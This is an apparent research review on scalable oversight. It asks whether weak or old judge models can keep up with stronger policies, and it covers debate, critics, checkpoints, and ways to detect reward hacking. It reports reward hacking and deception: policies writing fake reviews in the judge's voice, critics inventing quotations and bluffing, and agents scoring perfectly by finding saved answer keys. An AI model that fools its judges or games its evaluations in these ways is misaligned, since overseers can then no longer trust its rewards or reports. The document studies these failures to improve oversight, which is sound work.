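Quintin Pope gives perhaps the best reply in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). For most of prehistory, he argues, nearly everything a person learned died with them, because genes don't record learning. Once people could pass knowledge on through culture, their abilities improved very quickly with little genetic change. AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because it stores what a model learns directly in its parameters. Pope does accept that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research. His reply also doesn't refute Soares's claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals, because that claim doesn't depend on evolution.

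Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued for continuous AI progress in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Many groups compete to build useful AI, so before anyone has a system that is extremely good at something, someone will probably have one that is slightly worse. People will already be using that system and finding it valuable. He thinks humans surpassed other apes so quickly because evolution hadn't been selecting for technological ability, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness all along.

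The best answer to Christiano is that inputs can grow smoothly and still cross a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated him on this question in 2021, has long used the first nuclear reactor as an example. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, but at 1.01 the number of neutrons grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations. AI research might cross a similar threshold if each improvement made by AI led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size. Christiano would expect weaker AI systems doing research to have visibly sped up progress before then.

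Epoch's index fits Christiano's view better so far, though the arrival of reasoning models is a partial exception. But his argument concerns the best system available anywhere, and a developer may not be able to use a rival's model as its judge. Meta's step from Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark, for example, was large even though other companies had models with abilities in between. Soares's worry also doesn't require a jump, since good behaviour could fail to keep up with abilities that spread gradually.

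### Using intermediate models as judges

Training produces many checkpoints, and developers often build several sizes of a model. Using one of these as the judge, instead of the last released model, can narrow the gap between judge and policy.

OpenAI's first reasoning models show how much this could help. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.1 on Epoch's index and o1 scored 142.7, a difference of 13.6 points in a little over four months. The smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6, was available three months before o1. Using o1-mini as an intermediate model splits the single step into two, of 7.6 and 6.0 points.

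When a new generation is an ordinary step up rather than a jump, its smaller model is less useful as an evaluator. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and OpenAI's earlier o3 came closer to it, at 147.1, than GPT-5 mini did, at 145.9.

A developer can use checkpoints to divide the step more finely. The developer trains the policy until it has improved by a set amount, saves a copy, teaches the copy to judge, and tests it on answers of known quality. If the copy passes, it judges the next stage. The test matters because the copy may have inherited the old judge's mistakes and may share the policy's own. The calculations on chained oversight showed that adding more stages isn't always better, and the chain of models that Burns and colleagues tried helped on some tasks but not others.

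Competition makes this approach harder to follow, because every stage takes time for training and testing, and a model that sets a record typically holds it for only about seven weeks. A developer in a hurry could skip the intermediate judges, especially if the old judge's rewards are still rising and nothing appears to be wrong.

A new training method might still allow for judges of intermediate strength. If the method improves a model gradually, the developer can use a checkpoint from earlier in training as a judge, or apply the method to a smaller model. This is harder when an ability appears over a short stretch of training. Saving checkpoints more often might catch a version partway through the change. But if judging an answer takes the same ability as producing it, every checkpoint from before the change could be equally useless as a judge on that task.

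## Can critics and debate help a weak judge keep up?

A developer can also use the new model's ability to help the old judge. In debate, one player writes a solution, another attacks it, and the judge decides after reading both. If the same model plays both parts, the critic should get better at finding mistakes as the solver's mistakes get subtler. This may make the judge's task easier even though the judge doesn't improve.

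### Why one objection can be enough

The DeepMind policy persuaded its judge that a secretary could type the remaining letters in 128 orders, when the right count was 704. Without finding the right count, a critic could have refuted this by pointing out that the solution counts only orders that begin with 9. The order 7, 9, 6 is also possible if letter 9 arrives after the secretary has typed letter 7. A judge that couldn't derive 704 could still check that one order and see that 128 is too low.

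Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate as a training method in 2018, showed how far this idea extends in theory. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for a debate of $n$ rounds as

$$\exists p^1\,\forall r^1\,\exists p^2\,\forall r^2\cdots\exists p^n\,\forall r^n:\; v(x,p^1,r^1,\dots,p^n,r^n)=y$$

where $x$ is the question, $p^i$ are the solver's arguments, $r^i$ the critic's replies and $v$ the judge's verdict. The solver needs an opening argument that leaves it a good answer to every reply, and so on until the judge decides for $y$. Only the true answer may have this property. If longer questions can have longer debates, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution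 would take an impossibly long time.

That result assumes players who argue perfectly. Lechner and colleagues point out that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. They construct cases in which competing players never learn the right answers, while cooperating players learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

They also show that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true label after each guess, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes in the long run. In some debate problems, a learner that would make only $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge must make mistakes in proportion to $dk$ if the judge errs $k$ times. These are worst cases, but they show that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the policy.

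As a simplified case, suppose the critic objects to every solution, and the judge upholds a share $a$ of its objections to wrong solutions and a share $b$ of its objections to right ones. A wrong solution then earns an average reward of $1-a$ and a right one $1-b$, so the difference that trains the solver is $a-b$. The judge must therefore uphold objections to wrong solutions more often than objections to right ones, but it doesn't have to solve the problems itself.

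The critic's reward makes this harder. If the solver is right with probability $q$, the critic earns

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,b$$

on average. With $q=0.75$, making bluffs ten percentage points more convincing gains the critic three times as much as making sound objections ten points more convincing. The better the solver gets, the more training rewards the critic for bluffing.

### Debate in the DeepMind experiment

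Kenton and colleagues trained one policy as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The critic saw the problem and the solver's visible solution, but not its private reasoning. The judge then read the solution and the critique. It was the same frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as in the runs without a critic. The solver's reward was again the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share.

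| Training reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic raised peak accuracy by two percentage points, which recovered 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the answer-key peak. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps than it had without a critic, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. This stability matters more than the higher peak to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

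The debate results pool four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the judge-only results pool three. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent.

Slower training could also explain some of the lasting accuracy. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the debate policy may have had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. Two observations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Late in training, the solver no longer wrote fake reviews in the judge's voice, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. And when the researchers matched solvers and critics from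 different checkpoints, the solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%, so the game appears to have stabilized long before training ended.

The critic made some useful objections, often pointing out steps that the solver had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. It also made useless ones about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and these rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because doing so earned almost no reward.

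Training the critic seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, debate did no better than the judge alone and sometimes did worse.

### Bluffs and long critiques

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A solver that always loses learns nothing, since its right and wrong solutions earn the same reward. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. They think a critic will exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts it.

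The 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't have found it. Even with the limit, the critic became more aggressive, wrote in bold and sometimes dominated the game.

Bluffing was worst with the weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capitals. The judge often believed it. Debate still gave better results than the weakened judge alone, but the weakened judge's verdicts were much less reliable than the standard judge's.

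Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, recovered much of the loss. With rebuttals, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained without them. Rebuttals may help because once the solver denies that a quotation is in its solution, the judge can easily check. The judge did start to focus on mathematical details again, even though the solver's rebuttals were also full of capitals and accusations. In preliminary runs, the extra turn did not help the standard judge, which was already working well without it.

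The researchers also tried telling both players to mislead the weakened judge. The solver learned to ignore the instruction and give correct answers, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training. Peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, even though the judge's verdicts were worse.

A better critic might not fix this. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to label solutions correctly reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

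### A solver that improved while its critic cheated

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, was less reassuring. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic would agree with the solver at first, then denounce the solution in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

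The solver kept improving even as the judge upheld more bluffs and $b$ rose. Right solutions still earn more than wrong ones as long as $a$ is higher than $b$. If the judge upholds 90% of sound objections and 70% of bluffs, the solver usually loses, but right solutions earn 0.3 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours right solutions.

Several differences could explain why the DeepMind critic did less damage. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, from a standard set called MATH, and their policy could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some of the solver's gain may have come from learning to work within that limit. The policy was also good at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training, so the critic had little to learn except persuasion.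 On the harder DeepMind problems, the critic could also increase its reward by getting better at mathematics.

The rules also differed. The DeepMind critic had a tight word limit, and the solver spoke last in the three-turn version. Neither team varied the rules separately from the difficulty of the problems, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

### When a critique improves the verdict

A simpler test, without training, is whether a critique helps a weak judge label solutions correctly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They added competition maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A strong model wrote a solution and then criticised it, and a weaker model judged the solution.

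They measured the judge by macro-F1. For right solutions,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it accepts and $FN$ the number of right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

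The table compares a judge that sees only the solution, as in ordinary RLAIF, with one that also reads a single critique. The solve rates are for the strong model and the judge working alone.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solve rates | Solution only | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.761 |
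| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | – | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | – | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | – | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes, including gpt-oss on maths. Their main baseline is a judge that reads the solution and then the solver's defence of it. For gpt-oss on maths, the defence made the judge worse (0.682), and the critique didn't help compared with a judge that sees only the solution.

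The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pairing on code, the critic was no better than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than one percentage point. Both judges also checked less when they had a critique. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it did so in only 16% to 31%. Otherwise, it mostly summarised the critique.

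The gap in solving ability didn't predict success. The Gemini judge gained a lot even though it solved only one puzzle in eight. This is some of the best evidence that a critic can help a judge far weaker than the policy. But in these puzzles the judge can test a proposed rule against worked examples, which makes checking unusually easy compared with solving.

Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong solutions. Compared with reading the solver's defence, debate lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings on code and logic, and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right solutions. A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's benefit, since it favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues rechecked their results with Youden's J, the acceptance rate for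 right solutions minus the rate for wrong ones, and all five successes remained significant. Youden's J is also the reward difference that training depends on. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, it was about 29 percentage points higher with debate than with the solver's defence.

Rebuttals added nothing, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, but this critic could agree with the solution and had nothing to gain by attacking it. When it was wrong, it had usually accepted a bad solution, so there were few false objections to rebut. The same reader called the set-up a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate.

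That objection matters because the judges may mostly have copied the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, which mislead both models. But a judge that copies the critic scores well when the critic is honest, and would reject everything if training began rewarding the critic for every rejection.

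### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a method halfway between prompting and reinforcement learning. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker Qwen model judged every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each player picked the best of several attempts. If a player draws $n$ times from a pool of $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the answer ranked $R$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

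$$\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{R-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time instead of 2%.

Without a critic, this much selection made the programming solutions worse while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic fixed the problem. Letting the critic choose its most effective critique made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs.

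These results suggest that a prompted critic is enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic didn't help. The difference may be due to training. In the selection experiment, the solver can only choose among solutions it would have written anyway, one problem at a time. Over thousands of training steps, however, it can learn a trick that works against a fixed critic on every problem, so the critic must change to keep up. Arcadia Alignment also notes that harder problems or stronger selection might reveal a benefit from improving the critic.

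An older experiment supports the use of an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately after reading debates between models trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve judges' accuracy.

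For very weak judges, though, debate may be the wrong format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with what they agreed on. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that strong judges learn from the conflict, while weak ones find an agreed answer easier to check. However, cooperating models can agree on a mistake, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

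### A weak critic for a strong solver

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, reverse the roles. The weak model criticises instead of judging. Its comment needn't identify the mistake. A hint such as "check the boundary case" may be enough if the strong model knows what to do with it. Training repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each problem.
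2. The weak model comments on each answer.
3. The strong model revises the answer using the comment.
4. Software keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
5. The strong model learns to write, without the comment, as it would have written with it.
6. The updated model writes new answers, and the weak model comments on those.

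For an answer $y$ to problem $x$ with comment $f$, the fifth step minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to word $t$, and the bar means that training holds the second set of probabilities fixed. If the comment makes the model more likely to write "when $n$ is zero" at some point, training makes that phrase more likely there without the comment. The weak model never supplies an answer or a reward, so the strong model has no score from it to exploit.

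Before any training, comments from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 60 competition problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems. The weak model solved 40% of them on its own. In another test, a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model working alone followed a set of explicit instructions in at least one of 16 attempts 77.8% of the time. With comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 90.8%. But it was still 88.0% with comments selected because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so much of the gain probably came from having a second try. The quality of the comments mattered more on difficult science questions, where the same kind of bad comment wiped out the whole gain.

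Phi-4's average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.1% early in training, fell to 64.8%, and ended at 68.7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with comments from the 1.7-billion-parameter version rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on 121 held-out science questions, but ended at 39.3%.

In the fourth step, software has to check whether the revised answer is correct, so the method still needs a reliable evaluator. With an answer key, a developer could reward correct answers directly, and Jin and colleagues don't report how their method compares with doing so.

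### A much wider gap

At the end of the DeepMind debate runs, the policy's solve rate on the problems was only about eight percentage points higher than its judge's. The gap was larger for the weakened judge, but that judge was still a model of the same generation working under restrictions.

A capability jump would make the critic better at finding real flaws, but it would also make its bluffs more convincing and could make its sound objections harder to follow. Suppose a judge used to uphold 80% of sound objections and 20% of bluffs, but now upholds 60% of each because it can no longer tell them apart. The difference in reward between right and wrong solutions then drops from 0.6 to zero, even if the critic has correctly identified what is wrong with a solution.

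More turns of debate could help by narrowing the dispute to a claim that the judge can check. This works best when the strong model's advantage is in computation, as with a long proof that the judge could verify one line at a time. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts that the judge hasn't. If two debaters disagree about whether a new compound is toxic, a judge that doesn't know can't settle the question by following their argument, no matter how many steps they break it into.

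The judges that most need help from critics or debate may be the least able to use it. Qwen3-4B made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tried to check a critique, and Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability, which depends on the task. Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed only about half the time at a gap of 400 points, which suggests a similar limit, though the estimate extrapolates beyond their data.

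### Tasks without a checkable answer

The DeepMind runs, the critique tests and the weak-critic experiments all used tasks that software can mark. Kenton and colleagues warn that on open-ended questions, a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. They chose their word limits after trying different settings on maths, and nobody knows whether those limits would balance a debate about a research plan.

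Debate could work better for open-ended tasks such as judging a research plan, where a flaw in the reasoning is often what matters. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and finding a flaw in the reasoning didn't settle that. But if a critic of a research plan points out that the treated patients were younger than the untreated ones, the judge can see the problem without knowing how the experiment would have turned out. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break down vague judgments into specific objections like this, but they haven't tested it.

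The early evidence from harder subject matter is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge to assess. Human judges corrected their mistaken beliefs after reading the arguments. Weaker language models mostly did not improve comparably, and some became less accurate.

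Using the weak model as a critic doesn't avoid the problem either, because when a task has no answer key, something else must judge the revised answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for such tasks. In one version, a judge model compares the answers before and after revision and gives the critic 1 if the new one is better, 0.5 if they are about equal and 0 if it is worse. If that judge prefers longer or more confident answers, training will produce critics that ask for them.

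## How would developers notice that the judge no longer keeps up?

A critic can delay reward hacking, but the developer still has to notice when it begins. The average reward can't show when to stop training, because in Kenton and colleagues' experiment it kept rising after accuracy had peaked. A useful warning has to come from a measurement that the policy isn't being trained to improve.

### A stronger judge outside training

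Developers can occasionally check the policy's answers with a stronger judge that is too expensive to supply the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring every answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet, which cost about 20 times as much to run, served as the gold evaluator.

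On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's scores from Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The size of the difference means little, because one judge may simply be more lenient. If GPT-4o-mini always scored answers 30 points higher than Sonnet, the difference would be large from the start and never change. Real errors are less uniform, but a similar argument holds if a judge credits a fixed share $t$ of the criteria an answer meets and a fixed share $f$ of those it doesn't. When the answer meets a share $q$ of the criteria, its score is

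$$f+q\,(t-f)$$

which rises and falls with $q$ as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. Two judges with different fixed error rates could disagree by any amount, and the difference could drift as quality changed, but their scores would always move in the same direction. When one rises and the other falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

Sonnet could in principle be the judge whose scoring had changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question reached the length limit. This suggests that the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's scoring rather than Sonnet's.

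The paper's remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Gold score | Difference between judges |
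|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical | About half | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Scientific | None | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Scientific | About half | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On scientific questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The medical gain may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran only one set-up twice, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. With half the criteria dropped, the two runs had gold scores of 23.1% and 26.2%, a larger difference than the gain in the table.

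A stronger judge can also miss problems if it uses the same criteria as the training judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the training rubric, but mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The outside judge should therefore grade at least some answers without the rubric. It should also come from a different model family, since judges favour models similar to themselves.

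### Warning signs without a second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the same policy makes those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it. When $\Delta$ stops rising, the policy has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria, even if its reward is still going up.

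In each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' score, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. This is promising for a check that requires so few resources, but each run used a single random seed. Developers also can't use the measure to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

Another option is to have an AI agent read the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in each judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They compared the judge's score with and without the bonus to work out when hacking began. The agent saw only the prompts, rubrics, answers and final scores. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and searched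 for the training step where that behavior became established.

Across six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference date by 20 steps on average and by 82 at worst. Monitors that examined each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six, probably because a self-praising answer looks unremarkable until it is compared with earlier answers without the self-praise. All six runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted habits were also fairly easy to recognise. In Wang's experiment on school maths, most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes, which an agent looking for changes in style could easily overlook.

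### Tasks with known answers

A developer can include some problems with known answers in training, let the judge reward the model's responses as usual, and use the known answers only to check the judge. If the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones falls on these problems, or the judge's false positive rate rises, that is direct evidence that the judge is failing.

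Only wrong answers count toward the false positive rate. With 100 wrong answers and a rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. A policy that is right 90% of the time has to answer 1,000 problems to produce 100 wrong answers, so the check needs more or harder problems as the policy improves.

The main weakness is that problems with answer keys may not resemble the tasks the developer needs a judge for. A trick that works on every task, such as a fake review in the judge's voice, should show up in maths too, while a habit of citing impressive but irrelevant studies might appear only in research plans.

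The answer key can also leak. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that scored 100% on 47 contract-review cases because they had found the expected answers in saved files. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. One faulty case exposed the cheating because its "correct" answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

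### Small samples labelled by experts

For open-ended tasks, experts can label a sample of answers and the developer can compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. If the developer also uses those labels to improve the judge's instructions, they no longer give a fair test. Wahi's judge rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, while another model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. The judge's ratings exactly matched those scores 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

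If the 54 directories include the 15 with unchanged ratings, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a model adjusted to imitate those engineers scored the other 39, and some of the disagreement could come from that model's mistakes.

Wahi also found that a broken judge can look better than a working one. At one point the optimiser deleted the judge's scoring criteria, and the judge stopped returning usable ratings. The software filled in a 3 for everything, which reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 because people's scores tended to be near the middle. A developer should therefore check that the judge beats a constant score.

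### How many expert labels a judge can save

Because expert labels are expensive, developers can have the judge mark a large number of answers and use a small expert-labelled sample to correct its bias. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, it accepts 84% and experts accept 78%. The judge's acceptance rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is 79%.

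Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels any unbiased correction of this kind can save. Compared with using expert labels alone, the judge's verdicts multiply the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For accept-or-reject verdicts, this is the same number as the MCC. They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the policy's answers. The factor is then at most 2. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 500, even with millions of verdicts from the judge.

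Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy gets one answer in 100 wrong and the judge also makes one mistake per 100 verdicts. At best, the judge rejects the wrong answer and one right answer, so only half of its rejections are correct.

The saving is usually smaller. In an invented example, the policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 87% of the time, but the correlation $\rho$ is only 0.42, so the developer still needs about 820 of the 1,000 labels.

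The bound doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving, because the judge can then be right more often than the policy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises to a factor of 4. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with accept-or-reject verdicts, savings exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The bound is also about measuring a policy's average accuracy, so it doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from a judge.

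A judge that grades the policy's answers by comparing them with its own can rank a better checkpoint below a worse one. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One checkpoint gets those 70 and 10 more right, and a later one gets those 70 and 20 more. The judge agrees with the earlier checkpoint on 90 questions and with the later one on only 80, because the judge got all of those extra questions wrong.

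Developers also can't measure the judge's errors once and reuse the correction throughout training. If the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, and its true and false positive rates are $t$ and $f$, the policy's accuracy is

$$q=\frac{A-f}{t-f}$$

With $A=0.76$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, accuracy is 80%. If $f$ has risen to 0.5 since the developer measured it, the true accuracy is 65%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimate and can let them differ between kinds of answer. During training, the developer would still need new expert labels to keep the rates up to date.

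### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

Expert comparison tests, often called sandwiching, measure whether non-experts with AI help can match experts. For example, people without medical training could assess a new model's medical answers with help from the old judge and a critic, and doctors could then assess the same answers. If the two groups reach similar verdicts, the AI help is making up for the non-experts' lack of expertise.

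This tests the whole oversight method, including the debate or critique that supports the judge. However, it requires experts who can reliably recognise good answers, and it covers only the answers in the sample. A policy that keeps training against the judge may later learn to make mistakes that the non-experts would miss.

Developers can run a similar test with models alone. They could have a model from two generations ago judge the current one, and use the best judge available today, in place of the doctors, to check its verdicts. This would show how accurately the old judge evaluates a much stronger model while a better evaluator still exists for comparison.

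### Which checks survive a jump

If a new model is better than every available judge, the method in *Rubric Dropout* no longer has a gold evaluator. A second judge of similar strength could still help if it makes different mistakes, because the policy trains against only one of the two. But agreement between the judges would be only weak evidence that they are right, since in Wang's experiment some answers that fooled the larger judges also fooled a model from another family.

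Answer keys remain useful however capable the policy is, because software can compare its final answer with the known one. Expert labels remain useful as long as experts can work out whether an answer is right, even if that takes days. The bound from Dorner and colleagues matters most here, because the judge is now probably less accurate than the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure also doesn't need a stronger judge, but they tested it only on policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that reads the logs might still catch crude habits but would have more trouble with subtle errors.

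### A test before reusing an old judge

A developer could test an old judge on a new model before relying on its rewards:

1. Collect tasks with answer keys or expert labels that nobody has used to tune the judge. Include enough hard ones for the new model to get at least a few hundred wrong.
2. Have the judge mark answers from both the previous model and the new one. Calculate the true and false positive rates separately for each model.
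3. Ask the new model to write convincing wrong answers, and measure how often the judge accepts them.
4. Sample 64 answers to each task from the new model and keep the judge's favourite. Check that these favourites are right more often than answers chosen at random.
5. Train a copy of the new model on the judge's rewards for these tasks. Every 20 steps, check its accuracy on similar tasks kept out of training, and note when it peaks.

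Invented results for the second and third steps show why overall agreement isn't enough:

| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers that are right | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary wrong answers accepted | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's agreement with the key | 86% | 80% |
| Average reward for honest answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Convincing wrong answers accepted | 40% | 90% |

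Agreement falls by only six points, but the difference in reward between right and ordinary wrong answers shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3. The new model's convincing wrong answers also receive a higher reward (0.90) than its honest ones (0.84), so training would favour deception. The developer shouldn't use this judge without a critic or other help, and should repeat the test with that help in place.

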